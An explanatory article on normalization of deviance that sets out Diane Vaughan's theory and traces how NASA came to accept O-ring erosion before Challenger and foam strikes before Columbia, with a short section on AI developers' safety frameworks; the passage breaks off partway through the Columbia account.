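# Normalization of Deviance: How Organizations Drift Past Their Own Safety Limits, and Whether AI Developers Are Doing So

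## What is normalization of deviance?

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standard as normal. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996; enlarged edition 2015), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a booster flaw that its engineers had known about for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. People who study or manage safety in hospitals, aviation and computer networks have since adopted the term, and some researchers now apply it to AI companies.

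An example adapted from Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* shows the mechanism. A driver has a rule against looking at the phone while the car is moving. One evening the phone buzzes on an empty, straight road, the driver glances at it, and nothing happens. The following week, a glance in light traffic seems much like the last one, which was fine. Some months later the driver is reading whole messages at speed and thinks of it as a habit, if at all. The driver never decided to go that far, but compared each step only with the one before it, and the difference was always small.

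Someone who compares a new condition with the last one they accepted is using a moving baseline. Only a fixed baseline, which is the original rule, shows how far the driver has moved from that rule. This distance is usually called drift, meaning cumulative movement away from an original safety limit, whatever the cause. The term implies no blame, since some limits are too strict to begin with and should move.

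The phone example is misleading in one respect, because the driver knows that reading a message breaks a rule, while in Vaughan's account nobody at NASA was breaking one.

### What outsiders see and insiders do not

Vaughan had set out to study a case of organizational misconduct, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident seemed to have found one, with managers violating safety rules to keep to a launch schedule. Thirteen months into the project, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedural documents and found that the managers had complied with the rules in every case (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). She abandoned her hypothesis and started again.

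When the commissioners learned that NASA managers had repeatedly waived a formal constraint on launching, they took "waive" to mean roughly "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a document recording a formal decision to proceed although a stated requirement was not met, and managers signed it only after an extra review and further engineering analysis. The commission saw the repeated waivers as a history of negligence, while the people who had signed them saw proof that they had done the job properly.

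The deviance began in the hardware, which behaved in ways its designers had not predicted. The engineers and managers responsible for it then repeatedly revised how much of this behaviour they could accept. The change from the beginning of that sequence to the end looks scandalous, and the participants saw that too after the shuttle was lost. At the time, they were comparing each flight with the last one they had approved. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reproduces a passage from the book in which Vaughan writes that they carried on "as if nothing was wrong when they continually faced evidence that something was wrong".

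Popular versions of the idea often leave this out. In 2016, Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* passed on to computer-security professionals a definition that ends with people flagrantly violating procedures even though everyone involved knows better. Banja's *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (2010) is likewise mostly about knowing violations. In one of its cases, a hospital tried to prevent theft by requiring a second nurse to watch whenever a colleague threw away leftover medicine and to confirm it with a password. The nurses were busy and somewhat insulted by the rule, so they told each other their passwords and each signed for both.

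It seems reasonable to call that normalization of deviance as well, because the ward did come to treat a departure from its standard as ordinary, and Vaughan herself thinks the process helps explain deliberate rule-breaking in other organizations. But the ward's kind of deviance is easier to detect. An auditor with the rulebook would catch the violation within a shift, whereas the same auditor at NASA would have found every form filled in.

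### Vaughan's three-part explanation

Vaughan explains how a group of competent people came to accept a worsening flaw, why they went on accepting it, and why nobody outside the group stopped them. She attributes each to a different cause and argues that no single cause would have been enough.

She calls the first the production of culture, meaning how a work group builds shared beliefs about which risks are acceptable. At NASA, the engineers and managers assigned to a component judged its risk themselves and passed their judgment upward. When a flight came back with something unexpected, the group first treated it as a possible sign of danger, then analysed it, then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical engineering standard. After a successful flight, that standard became the precedent for the next decision, and the sequence repeated for years.

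The evidence also arrived in a form that was easy to fit with what the engineers already believed. Some signals were mixed, as when they fixed a fault and several clean flights followed. Others were weak because the cause looked like a fluke. When the trouble became frequent, it came to seem routine and therefore less alarming. Vaughan had seen the same pattern in earlier research on couples who separate, where the partner about to be left takes each warning as another ordinary bad week. She suggests that if all the damage had occurred at once, the signal would have been strong enough to challenge the group's belief. That is plausible, but it can't be tested.

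The second cause, the culture of production, is the set of beliefs that the group absorbed from its profession and its employer. Production pressure, meaning pressure from schedules, budgets or competition not to delay for safety, is central to it. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the fullest short statement of the theory, argues that this pressure acts on people before they consciously weigh anything. Engineers learn in training that cost, schedule and safety trade off against each other and that a good-enough design is normal, so compromise already looks like competent work by the time they assess a risk. The commission had supposed instead that managers felt the pressure and overrode safety because of it.

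NASA added its own demands. It expected the quantitative rigour of the Apollo programme, had promised Congress cheap and frequent flights, and required staff to follow an enormous body of procedure. Vaughan describes how these demands combined. The group concluded from past flight data that the boosters worked, although its members did not understand why they worked as they did. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged the long halt they would have needed to find out. Following every procedure then reassured them that their conclusion was right. This last step is the least intuitive part of the theory and perhaps the most important, because it means that compliance can contribute to the drift.

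Vaughan calls the third cause structural secrecy. Division of labour, hierarchy and specialised reporting can keep anyone from seeing the danger signals as a whole, even when no one is hiding anything. NASA had tried to guard against this with safety panels inside and outside the agency, and with a four-tier review before every launch in which people from outside the work group challenged its analysis. But the shuttle had some 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the work groups for nearly everything they knew about them. Reviews at the bottom tier involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but by the top tier they were down to two pages and ten minutes. Reviewers could challenge the reasoning they were shown, but found it much harder to spot a mistaken assumption underneath it. External safety regulators, who visited infrequently, heard about a problem only if NASA's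 engineers had already classed it as serious.

Vaughan's evidence is unusually good for a study of an organization. She worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, so she could trace what people wrote before they knew the outcome. But she studied only one case, which she chose because it ended in disaster. She also describes structural secrecy as arising from conditions common to all organizations, most of which never have a disaster of this kind. Finding the three causes in another organization is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, but is far from enough to predict a disaster.

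### The amoral calculator

Vaughan set out to replace the "amoral calculator" model, which she takes from the regulation scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz. In this model, managers face competitive pressure and a rule that stands in their way. They weigh what they would gain by breaking the rule against the penalty and the chance of escaping it, and break the rule if they expect to come out ahead. The most famous example is the Ford Pinto, a car with a known design flaw. A company memo compared the cost of a safer design with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 a life, and Ford went ahead with production.

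Vaughan abandoned her first reading of the Challenger disaster mainly because she found no knowing violation. The commission's report had seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The engineers who argued against the launch the night before had produced the risk assessments that cleared the earlier flights, so any gamble on those flights was theirs as well as the managers'. That is at least as strong a reason to reject that reading.

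Researchers rarely get to watch a decision to break a rule, so it is hard to say how often people weigh the costs and benefits first. Vaughan cites a review by the criminologist Peter Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of this kind in only two, though she accepts that it does happen. A case can also fit both models. In a well-known price-fixing conspiracy among makers of heavy electrical equipment, the executives knew that they were breaking the law and also regarded price-fixing as normal business in their industry.

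The difference matters most when deciding how to respond. A bigger fine may deter people who knowingly weigh the penalty against the gain, but it does nothing to people who believe they are complying. Dismissing the managers involved puts new people under the same schedule and reporting lines. Vaughan would still hold people responsible, but she puts more weight on bringing goals into line with resources, changing how information travels, and having inspectors on site often enough to notice what insiders have stopped noticing. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who had objected most vigorously to the launch, complained that she made the participants "sound like puppets".

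### Related theories

Vaughan built on earlier work by the British sociologist Barry Turner, who argued in the 1970s that disasters have an incubation period, months or years in which warning signs pile up unnoticed because they do not fit what people believe about the hazard. Normalization of deviance can be read as a close description of what happens inside an organization during that period.

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents (1984) is less closely related. Perrow, also a sociologist, argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly coupled, that small failures will eventually combine in ways no operator can follow or stop. He called these accidents "normal" because he considered them inevitable. They can happen even if no standard has slipped, so a plant could in principle have one in its first week.

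Many later writers have in mind a model from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes workers as moving freely within a space bounded by economic failure, an unbearable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Management pushes them away from economic failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from an unbearable workload. As they try small variations in how they do the job, they drift toward the safety limit, and safety campaigns push back with varying success. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the operation had each been saving time or money on their own work, and none of them could see how their choices combined. Rasmussen explains the pressures that cause the drift, but Vaughan better explains why the people involved don't notice it.

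Scott Snook, a US Army officer turned organizational scholar, coined "practical drift" to describe how people's daily work gradually departs from written procedure. He introduced the term in a study of how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. At NASA, people kept following procedure, but their judgment of what was acceptable changed. Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure", which draws on both Rasmussen and Vaughan, is the most general of these ideas. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises Dekker's idea as movement toward the edge of safe operation under sustained competitive pressure, with each small adaptation making the next easier to justify.

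### Safety frameworks at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI systems are open to the same process. One would usually measure drift at such a company against its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when they appear. A typical framework has two main parts. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that is meant to trigger stronger protections, such as the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. A required safeguard is a protection that must be in place once a model reaches the threshold, such as security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model, or filters that block dangerous requests. An if-then commitment joins the two. If testing shows that a model has crossed the threshold, the company will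 not release it, or in some cases will not continue developing it, until the safeguard is working. Barkett and colleagues point out that the company that wants to release the model generally runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and judges whether the safeguard is good enough. The company can also rewrite the framework, either loosening it to permit more or tightening it to permit less.

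## How did NASA come to accept damaged O-rings before Challenger?

When NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol designed the shuttle's boosters in the 1970s, neither expected hot gas to touch the rubber seals in the joints. By late 1985, both treated partly burned seals as an ordinary result of flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the decisions in between from memos, test reports and launch review records.

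### How the joint worked

Workers at the launch site built each booster by stacking four steel segments filled with solid fuel, which left three "field joints" per booster. At each joint, the lower rim of one segment slid into a U-shaped slot around the top of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.280 inches (7 mm) thick, sat in grooves and filled the gap between the rim and the slot. A layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel.

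At ignition, gas pressure drove the putty forward, and the air trapped ahead of it pushed the first O-ring, the primary, tightly into the gap. The ring had to seal almost at once, because the same pressure was also widening the gap, which reached its full width after about 600 milliseconds. If the primary moved too late, gas could blow past it, and the secondary ring was there to stop that gas. A similar pair of rings sealed the joint between the booster and its nozzle. Damage there was often worse, but Thiokol trusted that joint's secondary ring more.

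### Losing the backup, 1977–1983

Thiokol had calculated that pressure would squeeze the field joint tighter. In 1977 it filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint instead opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol did not think this opening, which engineers called joint rotation, would cause significant problems, and it scheduled no further tests of it.

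Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed. Leon Ray reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which the branch chief John Miller signed, warning of catastrophic failure and of a secondary ring that could lose contact with the metal. The commission found no reply to either. NASA came to treat a small opening in the joint as safe, although the joint was supposed to close. It fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims, metal strips that tighten the joint. When a review committee asked for full-scale firings with the fuel at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, NASA answered in September 1980 that its existing and scheduled tests were sufficient.

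In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R, its label for a part that has a backup but whose total failure could destroy the shuttle. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that it could not verify that the backup would work once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle programme, told the commission that he would have read this as Criticality 1, the label for a part with no backup.

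Erosion first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary ring. The original design allowed for no erosion, and this was the deepest found in any recovered field joint before Challenger was lost. Nobody raised the erosion at the readiness reviews for the next flight, and Marshall did not assign it a number in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected small holes in the putty, which could focus a jet of gas on one spot, and began testing better ways to apply it. NASA then found no damage in the field joints for more than two years, though it lost one pair of boosters at sea and could not inspect them.

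Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and on 17 December they changed the joint's criticality rating from 1R to 1. The joint now broke a programme rule that such systems must survive one failure, so NASA needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied this and said the boosters had seemed among the least worrisome parts of the programme.

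NASA's official position was now that a single ring was enough. But Glynn Lunney, the programme manager who had handled the waiver, still expected the second ring to work except when manufacturing tolerances added up badly. Managers at Marshall shared his view, although NASA had written no such exception into the waiver, and Thiokol and Marshall kept using the label 1R in some documents long afterwards. The people relying on the waiver were therefore reassured by the second ring, even though the waiver depended on one ring being reliable by itself.

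### Erosion becomes "acceptable", 1984

Two primary O-rings came back eroded from the tenth shuttle flight in February 1984, one from a field joint (by 0.040 inches) and one from a nozzle joint (by 0.039 inches). The episode clearly illustrates Vaughan's repeating sequence, which she divides into five steps: danger signal, official acknowledgement, review, official acceptance and launch.

The erosion was the signal, and Thiokol acknowledged it by filing a problem report. In its review, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. It also cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the motor's pressure. On 8 March, Marshall's managers described erosion as "acceptable" for the first time in any readiness review, according to the commission's appendix *Flight Readiness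 Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*. Headquarters accepted the argument later that month, and the shuttle flew on 6 April.

The working standard had moved from no erosion to anything up to 0.090 inches. The argument for this limit was more serious than an appeal to past luck, because it included a physical explanation, a predicted maximum and a test. But the deepest cut Thiokol had tested was only 0.005 inches deeper than the deepest predicted erosion, and the prediction applied only if the primary ring sealed.

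Vaughan's sequence fits the 1981 erosion less well because official acknowledgement was largely missing. Thiokol investigated the erosion, but Marshall left it out of the tracking system and the next readiness reviews.

Headquarters also asked Marshall for a formal review of the joints, but classed the request as outside the readiness process, so the launch could go ahead without an answer. The review was due by the end of May 1984, but Marshall did not give its final response until August 1985.

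One of NASA's own safety checks made the damage more likely. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to look for leaks. Marshall worried that the putty could hide a leaking ring at low pressure, so it raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 psi. The higher pressure opened more holes in the putty, and jets of gas could reach the rubber through them. In the nozzle joints, gas or heat reached the O-rings on one of the eight flights tested at 50 psi and on seven of the eight tested at 200 psi. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, agreed in testimony that the test could create the holes and said this had concerned him. NASA kept the higher pressure because missing a leaking ring seemed worse than making holes in the putty.

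### Cold weather and a second damaged ring, 1985

On 24 January 1985 the shuttle made its coldest launch yet, with its O-rings at 53°F. Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints and left soot in the grease behind them, which Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described as black as coal. Heat also reached a secondary ring for the first time. At a review on 8 February, Thiokol named low temperature as a cause of blow-by (gas passing the ring before it seals) and warned that the next flight might behave the same way, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". The company added that Florida had just had its worst temperature change on record, which made a repeat look unlikely.

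Thiokol's analysis filled 18 pages at a Marshall briefing. When it was presented at headquarters, two weeks after the first review, it had shrunk to a one-page chart that omitted temperature. The chart described the problem as an acceptable risk because of limited exposure and "redundancy", although the joint had officially had no redundancy for two years.

Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal pulled away from it. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The bench tests lacked the gas pressure that helps to seat a ring in flight, so they did not show that a real joint would fail at 50°F, but they gave a physical reason to take the January damage seriously.

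On 25 June, Thiokol took apart a different joint, a nozzle joint from a flight launched in late April, and found unexpected damage. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the predicted maximum, and had never sealed. Gas had also eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inches, the first time this had happened on any flight.

The 1984 calculation had left out this case. A ring that does not seal lets gas flow past and erodes much faster. Thiokol and Marshall blamed the leak test, which technicians had run on that joint at only 100 psi, and decided to use 200 psi on all later nozzle joints. On 2 July, Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as closed and, for the first time, offered a rationale for accepting erosion of a secondary ring. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, later asked him why the failure of the nozzle analysis had not made the field-joint analysis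 suspect too. He answered that the field joints were already getting the stronger leak test. That test addressed one reason a ring might not seal, but not cold, which Thiokol had identified as another in February.

### The constraint that stopped nothing

Marshall imposed a launch constraint after the June discovery. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or could show that it would not happen on the coming flight. Mulloy applied a weaker test. He told the commission that before each launch he checked whether recent damage was within the "experience base", meaning the range seen on earlier flights, and whether the old analysis still held. On that basis he waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

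The experience base against which NASA judged O-ring damage shifted over time. The table lists each flight before Challenger that came back with eroded O-rings, and how Marshall presented the damage at the next relevant headquarters review.

| Flight | Deepest field-joint erosion (inches) | Deepest nozzle-joint erosion (inches) | Marshall's description to headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 | none | no mention |
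| February 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | "acceptable" |
| April 1984 | none | 0.034 | no mention |
| August 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046 | "allowable" |
| January 1985 | 0.038 | none | "acceptable risk" |
| 12 April 1985 | none | 0.068 | no mention |
| 29 April 1985 | none | 0.171 | "closed" |
| June 1985 | none | 0.023 | no mention |
| August 1985 | none | 0.064 | "within experience base" |
| October 1985 | none | 0.075 | "within previously accepted experience" |
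| November 1985 | none | 0.039 | no anomalies |
| 12 January 1986 | 0.004 | 0.011 | no anomalies (three days after launch) |

O-ring damage became more frequent, and NASA came to accept it with less explanation. By December 1985, Mulloy was reporting no anomalies from a flight that had eroded O-rings in both nozzle joints. The erosion did not get steadily deeper, however, and in the field joints it was never again as deep as in 1981.

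Not everyone saw the damage as normal. On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that the company had been mistaken to fly "without fear of failure". He warned that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, people could die. Thiokol set up a task force and listed 43 possible redesigns of the field joint, but in October Robert Ebeling, a manager working with it, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delay. He had come to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had a fix. He said so to his colleagues on the task force but, he told the commission, "not to the right people".

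On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall also gave officials at headquarters a full history of the erosion, called the weak secondary seal in the field joint the most critical concern, and recommended faster work on a solution. They advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed the 200 psi leak test and met certain assembly conditions. The commission judged that the information in the briefing was enough to require a fix before the next flight. Structural secrecy can explain why senior officials did not know about the constraint or the cold-weather findings, but it does not explain why they let flights continue after the briefing.

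Marshall then lost track of the constraint. In December it asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, requested that the O-ring problem be closed while his colleagues were still looking for a fix. He later told the commission that he did so because he had been asked to. Mulloy said that he rejected the request, but staff had already entered it, and on 23 January 1986 they marked the problem as closed. Challenger launched five days later with no waiver on record.

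### Feynman's objection to the safety margin

Officials defended these decisions by arguing that erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut a ring could survive, which gave a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, replied that they had misunderstood the term. A bridge built to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. But if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The design did not allow for any crack, so the crack shows that its engineer misunderstood something, and O-ring erosion was the same kind of clue.

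The engineers did not completely understand what caused the O-ring damage, and Feynman allowed them to treat a defect as harmless only if they did. Thiokol's erosion formula was a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and some of the data points were twice or half the value it predicted. The strength of the gas jet depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict. The formula estimated how far a jet would eat into a ring, but did not account for the chance that the ring would fail to seal.

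The claimed safety factor was also generous, even by its own measure. By January 1986, Thiokol had shown that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut away. That was a little over three times the erosion from January 1985, but only about 2.4 times the erosion from 1981, and less than the 0.171 inches lost in the nozzle joint.

Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had originally planned to certify an engine for a given running time only after two sample engines had run for twice as long without failure. It then applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It also stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a broken blade. Feynman accepted that the cracks might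 be just a maintenance problem. The engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight, so the example shows standards slipping in a part of the shuttle that did not cause the disaster.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, NASA called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F. Ebeling heard the forecast at Thiokol's plant in Utah and gathered the engineers who knew the seals. At 8:45 that evening they began a conference call with managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. The commission reconstructed the call from testimony.

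Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the O-rings and slow them down, so the secondary ring might no longer be able to seal by the time it was needed. Lund then recommended against launching below 53°F. That number was easy to attack because it was the temperature of the coldest previous flight, not a tested limit, so the engineers were using a moving baseline too. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also blown past the seals in October, at 75°F.

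Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature and that Thiokol was trying to invent one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. By his own account, he added that they might have to wait until April to fly, though he doubted that anyone in Utah heard him. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

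Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case against launching again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, but stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, asked whether anyone had further comments, and nobody spoke.

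Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its motor was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. He said he had realized this only days later. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before other launches, and they may both be right. Marshall's managers routinely challenged Thiokol's data, which is useful when a contractor wants to fly. By doing the same when Thiokol did not want to fly, they put the burden of proof on the people warning of danger. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearing that nobody could have proved that the joints would fail in the cold, because five of the six did not fail.

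While his colleagues in Utah conferred, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, did cite a fixed baseline, saying he understood the motor to be qualified only for temperatures from 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that this range referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while the seals froze. He thought Marshall had some grounds to dispute the 53°F limit, but could not see how it could accept a launch below 40°F.

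The officials responsible for the final decision heard none of this. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich that night to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that he had not needed to, because managers at his level had resolved the issue and the launch violated no written criterion. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer, but this is one of several disputed explanations of the managers' motives.

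### Damage and temperature

Challenger lifted off at an air temperature of 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch. The Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was 28°F, give or take five degrees.

The argument the night before the launch focused largely on two damaged flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, which suggested that damage could happen at any temperature. The comparison left out the flights without damage. When the commission included them, it found damage to field-joint O-rings on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. (NASA lost the boosters from one of the 20, so their condition is unknown.) All four colder flights came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure in the field joints, but the pressure alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Among the 15 flights tested at 200 psi, the commission's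 records show damage on all four colder flights and only two of the 11 warmer ones.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from before the accident to fit a logistic regression, a curve that gives the probability of O-ring damage at each temperature. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely, and estimated that a field joint had at least a 13 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature, compared with about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

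The 13 per cent estimate is much less certain than the temperature effect, because it relies on extending the curve more than 20 degrees below the coldest flight on record. It would still have been a strong reason to wait. But it also means the launch had a good chance of succeeding, and Marshall would then have had a flight at about 30°F in its experience base.

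## Did NASA repeat the pattern with Columbia and afterwards?

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken through the leading edge of the left wing. Foam had been coming off the shuttles' tanks since 1981, and NASA's managers had come to regard the damage as something to repair between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces how they reached that view.

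### A requirement that no flight met

The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen so cold that, without insulation, thick ice would have formed on it and could have broken off at launch. The foam insulation prevented this, but it could break off too. NASA therefore required that the critical part of the tank shed no debris, apart from normal wear caused by heating. The orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, depended on tiles and carbon panels to survive the heat of re-entry, and some of this protection was so delicate that a thumbnail could mark it.

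Columbia's first flight, in April 1981, failed to meet the requirement, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers later said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. The board later found visible foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions it had pictures of, and inferred from tile damage that foam had come off on the others too. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents, 31 of them more than an inch across.

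Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, two wedges of foam shaped by hand near the struts that joined the tank to the front of the orbiter. The left ramp lost foam on at least seven flights, about one in ten of those with pictures good enough to show it. The table lists the losses before Columbia's last flight and three other debris incidents.

| Launch | What happened | How NASA dealt with it |
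|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | Left ramp lost a 19 × 12 inch piece | Closed after tile repairs |
| December 1988 | Debris from a booster's nose cap knocked off a tile | Closed after a change of nose-cap material |
| January 1990 | Foam loss reached into the left ramp | Closed; engineers added vent holes to nearby foam |
| June 1992 | Left ramp lost a 26 × 10 inch piece | "accepted flight risk" (one office); "not considered a flight or safety issue" (another) |
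| October 1992, March 1994 | Left ramp lost smaller pieces | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| April 1993 | Damage across a large area of tile | "in-family" |
| November 1997 | 308 hits on the orbiter, 109 larger than an inch | Closed ten missions later, at an "acceptable level" |
| October 2002 | Left ramp lost a 4 × 5 × 12 inch piece | Follow-up not due until after the next launch |

When NASA recorded a problem as an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. In 1983 the orbiter's managers met this requirement by repairing the tiles, and the review papers did not mention fixing the foam loss that had damaged them. By 1993, NASA was closing anomalies partly by classing the damage as "in-family", meaning within past experience and supposedly understood.

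NASA's two labels from 1992 officially meant different things. An "accepted risk" was a threat that NASA understood, could not completely eliminate and thought unlikely to recur. A problem that was "not a safety-of-flight issue" posed no threat. Managers came to use the labels almost interchangeably. Foam loss met neither definition. NASA did not understand why foam came off, and it came off on most flights.

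The 1997 case shows most clearly how the baseline moved. NASA had changed the gas it used to make some of the foam, and small pieces began to come off earlier in the launch and do more damage. Engineers tested thinner foam and vent holes over nine missions. Managers then closed the problem because foam losses had fallen to an acceptable level, roughly that of the flights before 1997, even though every one of those flights had also failed to meet the original requirement.

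NASA had an outside estimate of the danger. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight, and attributed about 40 per cent of that risk to debris. NASA praised the work but, in the board's view, did not make full use of it. But the estimate covered only the tiles, and the foam that destroyed Columbia hit a carbon panel.

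### The decision to keep flying

The October 2002 piece came off during STS-112, a flight of the orbiter Atlantis, and gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. The next two missions were STS-113 and Columbia's last flight, which was numbered STS-107 because NASA did not fly missions in numerical order.

NASA's photo analysts recommended recording the loss of bipod foam as an anomaly, as the agency had done after every earlier loss it knew about. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the meeting that decided against this. NASA instead told the tank's managers to find the cause by 5 December, although it planned to launch STS-113 on 10 November. It later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's return.

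At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank's project manager, Jerry Smelser, argued that foam had never endangered an orbiter in 112 flights and that experienced people had built the ramp. He also said the ramp's design had not changed, but it had. He presented the chance of losing foam as no higher or lower than on previous flights, which was not reassuring if the ramp had been losing foam on one flight in ten. NASA's safety office put the chance that the ramps would not shed foam again at 99 per cent. To get that figure, the office left out three known losses, treated flights without pictures as flights without losses, and assumed that the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, was as likely to do so as the left.

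The reviewers rejected the claim that foam was not a safety issue and called it an accepted risk instead, but they still approved the launch. Nobody had supported the decision with an engineering analysis, whereas Thiokol's 1984 case for accepting O-ring erosion had at least included one. The papers for Columbia's flight readiness review did not mention the October foam loss. The programme's rules required managers to discuss unresolved anomalies at the review, but the foam loss was classified only as an action.

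The board thought the schedule had influenced these choices. NASA was trying to regain the trust of the White House and Congress after overspending on the International Space Station, and it had promised to launch a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. That required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past their 180-day limit and made the Node 2 date unreachable.

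Senior managers denied undue schedule pressure, but many of the people working under them described a great deal of it, and the board believed the workers. However, the board found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" the foam decision.

### Columbia in orbit

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and the foam hit its wing about 82 seconds later at roughly 500 miles per hour (800 km/h). Photo analysts noticed the strike the next day. Of the three tracking cameras that might have shown it clearly, one had lost sight of the shuttle, another was out of focus and the third showed only the top of the wing. Bob Page, who led the analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, to look into getting military pictures of the wing in orbit. NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for such pictures during the flight, but the programme's leaders declined to seek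 them.

That same Friday, managers at NASA and its contractor United Space Alliance decided that analysing the impact could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They used a formula called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will cut into a tile. Tests had validated it for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the engineers initially estimated this piece at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large.

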